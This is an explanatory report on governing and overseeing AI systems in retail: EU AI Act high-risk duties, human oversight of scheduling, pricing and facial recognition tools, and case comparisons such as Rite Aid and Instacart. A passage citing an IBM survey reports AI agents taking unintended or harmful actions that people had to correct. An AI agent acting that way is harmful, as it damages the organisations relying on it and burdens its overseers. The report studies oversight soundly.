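The list in Annex III is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A markdown model that sets 120,000 prices a day can lose a grocer a lot of money without being high-risk, because the list addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Price tests like Instacart's would not be on the list either, although EU consumer law requires online sellers to disclose personalised prices.

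Scheduling is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a retail or logistics company whose software ranks workers for each shift by punctuality, missed shifts, ratings and how often they accept the shifts they are offered. Workers with low rankings may get fewer shifts and lower variable pay, so the system is high-risk. A simpler tool might use only contracts, availability and forecast sales, without evaluating workers. But Annex III also covers decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, and an hourly worker's income depends on her shifts. A cautious retailer would treat the simpler tool as high-risk too.

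These examples are not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The high-risk rules still apply when a manager approves every roster, because the European Commission treats the system's purpose as decisive. Systems that only do minor tasks, such as compiling attendance records that staff have already entered, can be exempt, unless they profile people. If a forecast, a ranking and a roster from separate programs together determine who works on Saturday, the Commission treats the programs as one system, even when AI agents connect them.

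A department can also make a system high-risk by using it for a new purpose. If a retailer buys a chatbot to write product descriptions and a store manager starts using it to rank job applicants, the retailer may count as the provider of a high-risk system, with a developer's duties. The original provider must normally supply documentation and technical access. But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it need not do so if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

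### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, which include those used for hiring, staff management, credit scoring and facial recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems.

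The 2028 date matters less to most retailers. It could apply to a medical device with an AI safety component in an in-store clinic. The Omnibus moved machinery, such as warehouse robots, out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The EU will instead add AI safety requirements to its machinery law, also by August 2028.

Some older systems may be exempt, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union extends this exemption to new copies of the same model if the design is unchanged. A retailer could therefore start using a 2026 scheduler in 2028 and have no duties under Article 26, the main provision on deployers.

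Scheduling software changes often, so the exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. The original Act's preamble equates it with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. That test is hard to apply to an older system that never had such an assessment. A retailer that wants to rely on the exemption would need its vendor to record every change to the ranking formula.

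The duty to support AI literacy already applies, and it covers the markdown tool as well as the scheduler. From February 2025, the Act required firms to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. The Omnibus softened this duty in July 2026, so firms must now take measures to support staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The measures must take account of staff's experience and the people the system affects. Training requirements are stricter for people who oversee high-risk systems.

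Disclosure duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design customer chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A shop that uses facial analysis to estimate customers' ages needs a clear notice at the entrance, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*.

### What the vendor must make possible

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unusual results, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to reject or reverse an output and stop the system safely. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

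For a scheduling tool, that might mean showing the manager which records lowered an employee's ranking and letting her move a shift without rebuilding the roster. An override button would not be enough if the tool showed only a name and a score.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the retailer's duties when it uses the system. The retailer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

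The Act also gives people significantly affected by such a decision a right to an explanation of the system's role in it. A retailer must also assess how an AI system could affect customers' fundamental rights before using it to score their credit.

### A scheduler bought by IT and used by stores

Suppose that in 2028 a supermarket chain with 400 stores in the EU adopts a new scheduling tool that ranks staff as in the Commission's example. IT chooses the vendor and manages the contract, and store operations uses the tool every week. The chain could divide the duties like this.

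| Duty | Who could hold it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Head of store operations | The vendor's instructions, passed on by IT |
| Oversee the rosters | Trained store managers | Time, and authority to change shifts |
| Check the input data | Human resources (HR) for staff records, IT for data feeds | Corrections from stores |
| Monitor results | A reviewer in store operations | Logs from IT and complaints from HR |
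| Suspend use and report risks | A named senior executive | IT to stop the tool, legal staff to notify the authority |
| Keep the logs | IT | Access to records held by the vendor |
| Inform workers | HR | A plain description of how the tool ranks them |

Article 26 expressly lets the deployer organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, so the law does not prescribe the arrangement in this table or any other. The duties belong to the firm, so it can't defend itself by showing that monitoring was store operations' job and not IT's. The firm can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a retailer with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million.

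The firm can't simply pass the duties to the vendor either. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes deployers that treat Article 26 as "the vendor's job". Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidance on the Act's disclosure rules defines a deployer as the party responsible for deciding to use a system and for how it is used. A deployer doesn't need technical control of the system, so a supermarket that runs the scheduler on the vendor's computers is still the deployer.

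"Support" in Article 26 should include enough time. If a store has 80 employees who each work five shifts a week, the manager has 400 shifts to check. With 20 minutes to approve the roster, she has three seconds per shift. Even if she is well trained and free to change anything, she can't check in that time whether the tool has treated each person fairly. The firm could reduce the task by directing her to employees whose hours have fallen sharply. It also needs to make sure she can restore those hours without being penalised for missing a labour-cost target.

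Monitoring has to cover patterns as well as individual shifts. Suppose a cashier declines evening shifts because she has to collect her children, so the tool lowers her ranking. Her week falls from 25 hours to 20, which loses her €70 a week at €14 an hour. Her manager, HR and IT might each see nothing unusual. But the reviewer combines the logs with staff records and finds that women across the chain have lost an average of three hours a week and men half an hour.

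The tool may be discriminating against women even though everyone has followed the instructions. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think using a system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. If the firm identifies a serious incident, which can include a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Legal staff would help decide which rule applies, but the executive shouldn't wait for a final legal answer before suspending the tool.

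As with the markdown tool, the firm needs a fallback, such as a simpler version of the scheduler that doesn't use the rankings. Without one, the executive will be under pressure to keep a suspect system running.

Finding bias by ethnicity would be harder, because EU law protects ethnic data more strictly than data on sex. The Omnibus now lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when no other data would work. They must limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. This permission could help a retailer check whether its system's errors affect one group more than others, but it doesn't require the retailer to do so.

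### The two-person rule for facial recognition

The high-risk rules cover facial recognition only "in so far as" other EU or national law permits it, according to the extract from Annex III in Statewatch's *Annex I*. Data protection law already restricts the use of biometric data to identify people, so a retailer can comply with every duty in the AI Act and still have no lawful basis for scanning faces. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over a system that scanned shoppers for people banned from its stores.

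If the use is lawful, Article 14 bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover a system that only checks that an employee is who she claims to be, such as one that unlocks a till.

The EU rule requires each person to verify the match separately. In the Foodstuffs trial, two employees had to agree on a match, but the company's rules did not require them to decide independently. A vendor could enforce the EU rule by hiding the first person's answer until the second has entered theirs, and by withholding any instruction to approach the shopper until both have confirmed the match.

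Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult even for people who do it for a living. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In a further test, they did no better than students. At that rate, a check by a second person would reduce the share of false matches accepted to about 2% at best. The reduction would be much smaller if the same lookalikes fooled both people.

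Some officers were very accurate, but length of experience did not explain their accuracy. A retailer may therefore gain more by testing employees and choosing the best than by giving everyone the same hour of training. Article 14 allows this, since it requires competence as well as training.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, doubts that laws should rely on human overseers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to perform the oversight required of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise faulty systems, because the promise that a person will catch errors makes a system seem safe enough to adopt. If the system then causes harm, the institution and the vendor can blame the overseer.

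Green writes about governments, but the same thing can happen in retail. A chain could buy scheduling software that treats parents unfairly, point to the managers who approve the rosters, and blame them when somebody complains. Rite Aid's policy let employees judge each facial recognition match, which gave the company a similar reason not to measure the software's errors.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review the case. A retailer has no electorate to consult, but it could test the people who oversee its algorithm. The supermarket chain could place 40 deliberately unfair shifts in practice rosters. If managers found only 10, the chain would know that their approval was a weak safeguard and could change the tool before launch.

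### How well overseers perform

Recent experiments support much of Green's first point. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from simulated AI that sometimes favoured a racial group. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose its members up to 90% of the time. Some could still be influenced even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

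The participants were not professional recruiters, and the researchers designed the AI's bias. But the experiment closely resembles a retail use that the Act classes as high-risk. A hiring manager who would choose fairly without AI could approve a biased shortlist without feeling that the software had made the decision. However, when participants took a test of unconscious associations before screening candidates, they became 13% more likely to choose people who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job.

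Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

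A retailer may still have reason to keep the manager involved when the software is more accurate on average. Most of these experiments measured overall performance, while Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and rights. A manager might make the average roster slightly worse but stop one that sends a pregnant employee to unload lorries at night. A firm needs to measure the manager's effect on both overall performance and these risks, since a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other.

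### Replies to Green

The Act doesn't rely on the overseer alone, because providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check the quality of their data and test accuracy. The Commission doesn't let the presence of a human reviewer change a system's classification, which removes one of the incentives that worry Green. But for hiring and scheduling tools, providers generally assess their own compliance, so the retailer may be the first outsider to discover that a system is faulty.

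In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are often unreliable, since their competence or incentives may be poor, and argues for institutions that check them. He also finds that the Act gives little guidance on how to make oversight effective. In the supermarket, someone outside store operations could re-examine a sample of approved rosters each month and compare the managers' decisions.

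Green's objection is more persuasive for the manager with three seconds per shift than for the reviewer who compares women's and men's hours across 400 stores, because the reviewer has time and evidence that no individual manager has. The Act requires both kinds of oversight, but it doesn't make a firm prove that either one catches errors.

### California and the effect of adding a person

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology, approved in 2025, apply to large businesses that use it for significant decisions, including hiring, pay and the allocation of work. These businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify affected people before using the technology, and those people can ask how it reached a decision about them. In some cases people can also opt out, but a business need not offer this for work allocation if its system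 works as intended and does not discriminate unlawfully.

The rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. In the EU, having such a reviewer would be one of the duties that come with a high-risk system.

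A supermarket in California therefore has a reason to appoint a capable reviewer, which could improve its rosters. But it also has a reason to claim that a hurried manager is a capable reviewer, and if no one challenges the claim, its employees lose the notice and the right to an explanation. Green's objection applies more strongly in California than in the EU, because having a human reviewer can remove the other safeguards.

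## The cases compared by who did each oversight task

The EU's AI Act holds a retailer responsible for using a high-risk system properly but lets it divide the work among its staff. The companies in the earlier cases divided the work in different ways, and most have published only some details of who does what.

The table shows who did each of the five oversight tasks. "Business unit" includes stores as well as pricing and merchandising departments. "Central team" means head office, or a group there that sets rules for other departments. "Nobody" means a regulator or researcher found or alleged that no one did the task. "Not public" means published accounts don't establish who did it.

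| Case | Goal and limits | Approving use | Monitoring | Stopping or correcting | Answering to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesco, claimed pricing pilot | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Instacart tests, partner grocers | Business unit | Not public | Business unit for sales, not public for fairness | Vendor | Vendor |
| Instacart tests, Target's storefront | Vendor | Vendor | Not public | Vendor | Vendor |
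| Rite Aid, facial recognition | Central team | Central team | Nobody | Business unit for one alert, central team for shutdown | Not public |
| Foodstuffs, facial recognition | Central team | Central team, business unit | Central team | Business unit for one match, not public for a pause | Business unit, central team |
| Car-parts chain, stock | Not public | Not public | Not public | Business unit | Not public |
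| Zara, clearance prices | Business unit | Not public | Not public | Business unit | Not public |
| Zalando, discounts | Not public | Not public | Business unit | Business unit | Not public |
| Walmart, company-wide | Central team | Central team | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Target, company-wide | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| IKEA, company-wide | Business unit, central team | Central team | Not public | Not public | Not public |

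Instacart counts as the vendor on Target's storefront even though Target had bought nothing from it. For the car-parts chain, Zara and Zalando, "not public" often means only that the researchers were studying something else.

### Patterns and exceptions

IT does not appear in any of the 55 cells. Engineers must have been involved in most of these cases, since someone had to connect the stock feeds and cameras. But regulators, journalists and researchers mostly asked about prices, alerts and profits, and the companies mostly described policies. In some cases, a vendor also does work that an in-house IT department might do elsewhere. Foodstuffs North Island says its vendor may see personal data only to support and maintain the system, and may not use the data to train the vendor's models. A retailer can therefore learn little from these cases about what its own engineers should monitor.

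Business units appear most often under stopping or correcting, but in that role they could change only single decisions, such as an alert, a price or a part. Instacart and Rite Aid are the only cases where the table shows who switched off a whole system, and both companies acted when bad publicity had begun or was imminent. Zara's franchise managers came closest to being able to switch a system off locally, because they could ignore the pricing system altogether.

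Eight of the 11 rows do not show who answered to the people affected. Foodstuffs is the clearest exception. When a person asks to come off a watchlist, Foodstuffs North Island now requires the store to record why it agreed or refused, and audits whether stores follow the process. The company is a co-operative whose members are the owner-operators of its 320 stores, according to a statement on the New Zealand news site Scoop. The head office is therefore not fully independent of the stores it audits.

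The table's only "nobody" entry, for Rite Aid, comes from a regulator that had obtained the company's internal records. Retailers have little reason to announce that nobody is responsible for a task. Competent staff may be handling some of the tasks in the 29 cells that say only "not public", but others may have nobody doing them, as at Rite Aid.

### How far the cases stand for the trade

All the companies in the table are large, although individual Foodstuffs stores are not. The table includes Rite Aid and Instacart because investigators examined them, Zara and Zalando because they shared data with researchers, and Walmart and IKEA because they chose to describe their own arrangements. These cases can show how oversight works or fails, but not how often it does either.

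Two surveys cover many more companies, but both come from firms with something to sell. Berkeley Research Group (BRG), a consulting firm, surveyed 100 retail leaders in August 2025 for *AI in Retail: In Pursuit of Meaningful AI Adoption*, published that November. Half worked in North America, and BRG's charts cover only that half. Among these North American leaders, 54% already used AI in merchandising strategy and pricing. When asked which risks their company's AI policy addressed, 63% chose human oversight and accountability, and 29% chose bias and fairness.

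The percentages fit a total of 49 answers, so 29% is about 14 people. Even in a random sample of that size, either figure could easily be 13 points too high or too low, and BRG doesn't explain how it recruited its respondents. The gap between them is still large enough to take seriously. Someone told to oversee a pricing model, but not to check it for bias, will probably look for lost margin instead.

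Four in five of the 100 respondents were owners or top executives, and BRG warns that they may not know how their staff use AI from day to day. BRG also says it is common for a retailer to bring in an AI pricing tool while its merchandisers carry on with the old process, until no one knows what the prices should be. Two parties are then responsible for the same price, and each can blame the other for it.

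IBM Institute for Business Value's *Embedding AI in your brand's DNA* (2025) reports a larger survey, of 1,500 executives in 15 countries, which IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics conducted in the third quarter of 2024. Half the executives worked in retail and half for consumer products companies, and the governance results combine the two groups. The executives said whether they agreed with statements about their company's approach, then whether the company had fully implemented related tools and regularly reviewed and updated them.

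| Statement about the company | Agreed | Related tools | Fully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear structures, policies and processes for AI governance | 87% | Governance frameworks or policy tools | 23% |
| Defined roles for everyone involved in AI | 84% | Accountability tools | 11% |
| Ethical impact assessments | 91% | Bias and fairness tools | 16% |
| Regular assessments of security threats | 77% | Risk and safety tools | 26% |

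In a press release, IBM (2025) calls the difference "a critical gap in operational oversight", but the two sets of figures measure different things. A committee that keeps a spreadsheet may know exactly who is accountable for each model and still have no "accountability tools". IBM sells AI software and consulting, so it has a reason to treat missing tools as missing oversight. Executives also have a reason to say their own company's governance is clear. The share of companies with working governance is probably well below 87% and above 23%.

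The executives surveyed also expected their companies to spend 1.04% of revenue on AI from IT budgets in 2025 and 2.28% from other budgets, so more than two thirds of the money would come from outside IT. Engineers could then be repairing systems they do not know well, because they did not choose them and may not have tested them.

### Inside one fashion retailer

Interviews can reveal problems that executives leave out of surveys. In *AI as Amplifier*, Chan (2026) studied an unnamed Fortune 500 fashion retailer. Between January and May 2026, ten people, including the general counsel, technology and security staff, a regional manager and a store manager, gave individual interviews, most lasting 30 to 45 minutes. Six assistant store managers joined a focus group. Chan fully transcribed three of the interviews, took notes in the other sessions, and then looked for themes.

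A leader in data and AI engineering told Chan that the company was "not good at guardrails". A regional manager said that employees did not want to use the approved AI tool and eventually installed other tools on their own devices, which put the company's data at risk. This practice, which companies often call "shadow AI", weakens any approval process because a governance team can review only the uses it hears about. IKEA's clearance process or Walmart's list of approved tools could work as intended and still miss a manager who ranks job applicants with a chatbot on her phone.

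A senior architect at the retailer described using AI to research a problem and checking the answer before submitting it. The answer used general industry terms instead of the company's own, and the architect's manager concluded that the architect had neither done nor checked the work. The architect ended up on a performance improvement plan. This is only the architect's account, and Chan doesn't report the manager's side. But if employees believe that visible use of AI will get them into trouble, they are less likely to report its mistakes.

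Chan recommends giving staff approved tools that they will want to use, letting store managers override algorithms, keeping decision logs that auditors can check, and creating independent ethics boards. The interviews show why a retailer might want these measures but don't test whether they work. Chan acknowledges that one company may not represent others, that participants may have given answers that made them look good, and that the study left out customers. The study also didn't compare departments that share oversight with departments that don't.

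### A division of tasks for a markdown model

This hypothetical example uses the markdown model from the first section to show how a retailer could fill every column of the comparison table. Suppose a chain of 400 stores makes 120,000 markdowns a day and divides the work as follows.

| Work | Accountable person | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, price limits and results | Head of pricing | Pricing analysts |
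| Approving a new version | Head of pricing | IT tests the data, central reviewer tests for fairness |
| Stock data and uptime | Head of retail systems in IT | On-call engineer |
| Weekly sample of prices | Head of pricing | IT draws the sample, pricing analysts judge it |
| Fairness checks | Central reviewer | Reviewer, with data from IT |
| Stopping the model | Head of pricing | Duty pricing manager or on-call engineer |
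| Complaints and refunds | Head of pricing | Customer service, with copies to the reviewer |

Each row has one accountable person, but several of the tasks need people from both departments. IT draws the weekly sample so that pricing analysts can't choose prices they already know to be right. The central reviewer, whose bonus does not depend on margin, reports to the finance director.

Either the duty pricing manager or the on-call engineer can stop the model without asking anyone. If the stock feed fails on a Friday evening, the engineer can stop the model without first deciding whether pricing is her responsibility. While the model is off, stores use a fixed rule, such as 25% off on the day before the use-by date and 50% off on the last afternoon. Restarting the model requires both people, because the engineer can confirm that the feed works and the pricing manager can confirm that the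 new prices make sense.

Letting either person act alone will cause some false alarms. Suppose an evening on the fixed rule costs the chain £5,000 in lost sales and extra waste, while a real fault left until Monday costs £200,000. Stopping the model is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 2.5% (£5,000 ÷ £200,000). If the engineer thinks the chance is one in ten, she should stop the model, because ten such stops would cost £50,000 and prevent one loss of £200,000 on average.

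The engineer may see it differently if her appraisal depends on uptime, because she would take the blame for nine false alarms and perhaps get no credit for the loss she prevented. The chain should therefore judge her on whether stopping was reasonable given what she knew that evening, even if the feed turned out to be fine.

### What a weekly sample can find

At 120,000 markdowns a day, the model makes 840,000 price changes a week. If 2% are wrong, 16,800 customers or groups of customers could see a bad price. If analysts check 150 changes chosen at random, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98^150, or about 4.8%. The check therefore finds at least one error about 95% of the time, assuming the analysts recognise every error they see. At two minutes per price, the check takes five hours.

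Rarer errors need a larger sample.

| Share of changes that are wrong | Wrong changes per week | Chance that a sample of 150 includes an error | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16,800 | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 8,400 | 78% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 4,200 | 53% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 840 | 14% | 2,995 |

A chain with ten times as many price changes could use a sample of the same size and have nearly the same chance of finding an error. The analysts' attention matters much more. If they recognise only half the wrong prices they see, a 2% error rate is as hard to find as a 1% rate, and the chance of finding an error falls from 95% to 78%.

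Finding an error is also easier than measuring how common errors are. If 2% of changes are wrong, a sample of 150 will contain three errors on average. But if the analysts find three, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 6%. They should look for the cause of each error and check more prices before telling the head of pricing that the rate is 2%.

A random sample can easily miss errors concentrated in a few stores. Suppose the model gets 10% of prices wrong in 20 of the 400 stores and none wrong elsewhere. Across the chain, 0.5% of changes are wrong, so the weekly check has a 53% chance of finding one. If the analysts took 30 changes from those 20 stores, they would have a 96% chance. They don't know in advance where the errors are, but they can take separate samples from likely places, such as stores that are newly opened, get many complaints or are in poorer neighbourhoods.

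Some problems will not appear in any sample of individual prices. If chicken is £2 in one district and £2.50 in another, both prices may be within the limits, and an analyst would pass each. The central reviewer therefore has to compare average discounts between groups of stores and ask why they differ. An AI specialist whom Chan interviewed argued that people hold AI to a higher standard than humans, even though its bias is easier to measure and correct. AI bias is easier to measure and correct only if a company keeps the necessary records. Neither Rite Aid nor Foodstuffs had the records needed to compare error rates between ethnic groups.

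### One accountable owner or several

The hypothetical chain splits accountability among three people. It could instead put one executive in charge of everything, or make the heads of pricing and IT jointly accountable for the whole system. Making one person accountable makes it clear who is responsible when something goes wrong, and should make it faster to stop the system. Sharing accountability brings in different expertise and makes it harder for one department to put its own interests first. The cases contain evidence for both approaches.

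Rite Aid shows that problems can persist when many people know about them but nobody has to act. According to the FTC, the company's first vendor had warned that "without good quality photos, an enrollment is not useful". An employee and an executive also raised poor images and false alerts with vendors. More meetings between these people might have achieved little if none of them had a duty to remove bad entries from the watchlist. Instacart and its partner grocers both took part in the price tests, and neither gave shoppers a full answer. But Instacart could end every test at once because it controlled the software.

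Responding quickly matters more as companies give AI agents more to do. Georgia CEO's *New IBM Study Finds CIOs & CTOs Face Growing AI Control Gap* (2026), a reprinted IBM announcement, covers a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives across industries. In the previous year, their organisations averaged 54 incidents in which an AI agent did something unintended or harmful and a person had to correct it. About 17% of these, or roughly nine per organisation, were serious and took more than four hours to contain. Containment takes longer if a retailer needs two departments to meet before it can stop an agent.

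But an owner also needs control over the system. In the same survey, two thirds of the chief information officers and chief technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and 70% of all respondents said teams across the business deployed technology faster than IT could track it. Technology chiefs may exaggerate their lack of control because it gives them an excuse when something fails, and IBM sells products that it says increase control. Even so, an executive who can't see a markdown model's data or switch it off can do little to prevent the failures they would be blamed for.

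Naming an owner does not guarantee that the work gets done. An earlier FTC order, in force from 2010, required Rite Aid to have a written security programme and an independent assessment of it every two years. Rite Aid had a named officer in charge of vendor reviews, but the FTC alleges that the company often failed to follow its own procedure. Someone outside the security department had to check whether the reviews took place.

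The argument for sharing oversight is strongest where the system's owner would benefit from ignoring a problem. Instacart had the power to stop the price tests, but it also sold them. When Rite Aid made its internal case for expanding facial recognition, it listed no risk to the people the system might misidentify. A reviewer with no stake in either project might have objected earlier, but would have needed enough authority to delay a launch.

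The other reason to share oversight is to use the merchants' knowledge. If the car-parts chain had given IT sole control of its algorithm, it might have lost the merchants' profitable overrides on new parts along with the many that lost money. But the merchants could contribute what they knew without being accountable for the whole system, for example by entering a forecast while one person remained accountable for the results.

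Sharing a decision adds little if the second person doesn't really examine it. Zalando's pricing managers, for example, approved discounts in batches of thousands, whereas both employees at Foodstuffs had to look at each match.

Executives surveyed by the IBM Institute for Business Value variously reported that AI centres (31%), HR (22%), AI committees (18%) or IT (17%) led the training of staff to work with AI. IBM calls this approach disjointed and recommends a joint team from HR, IT and the business that reports to top executives, who would measure its results. But the figures may only reflect differences between companies that each have one clear leader for this training.

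Much of the disagreement depends on why oversight fails. If people know about a fault but leave it to somebody else, the company needs one person who has to act. If the person in charge lacks information or profits from the fault, the company needs someone else who can see the results and object. Oversight of a markdown model can fail in either way, so the hypothetical chain lets one person stop the model but gives the fairness checks to a reviewer outside both departments.

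The retailer must still decide who has the final say when the accountable owner and the reviewer disagree. Suppose the reviewer finds that food close to its use-by date is 20% off on average in poorer neighbourhoods and 30% off elsewhere. The model has learned that shoppers in the poorer areas, who have fewer other shops nearby, will buy at the higher price. The head of pricing replies that the model is meeting its revenue goal and that every price is within the limits. The fairness check is only advice if she can overrule the reviewer, but if the reviewer can permanently block the prices, she can reasonably say that she is no longer accountable for revenue.

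The chain could let the reviewer suspend the disputed prices for one week while an executive above both the reviewer and the head of pricing decides and records the reason. This keeps one person accountable for the final decision and gives the reviewer some power. However, the pricing department would lose a week of higher revenue each time, and the executive may care as much about margin as the head of pricing does. None of the 11 rows in the comparison table shows how a real retailer settled a dispute like this.
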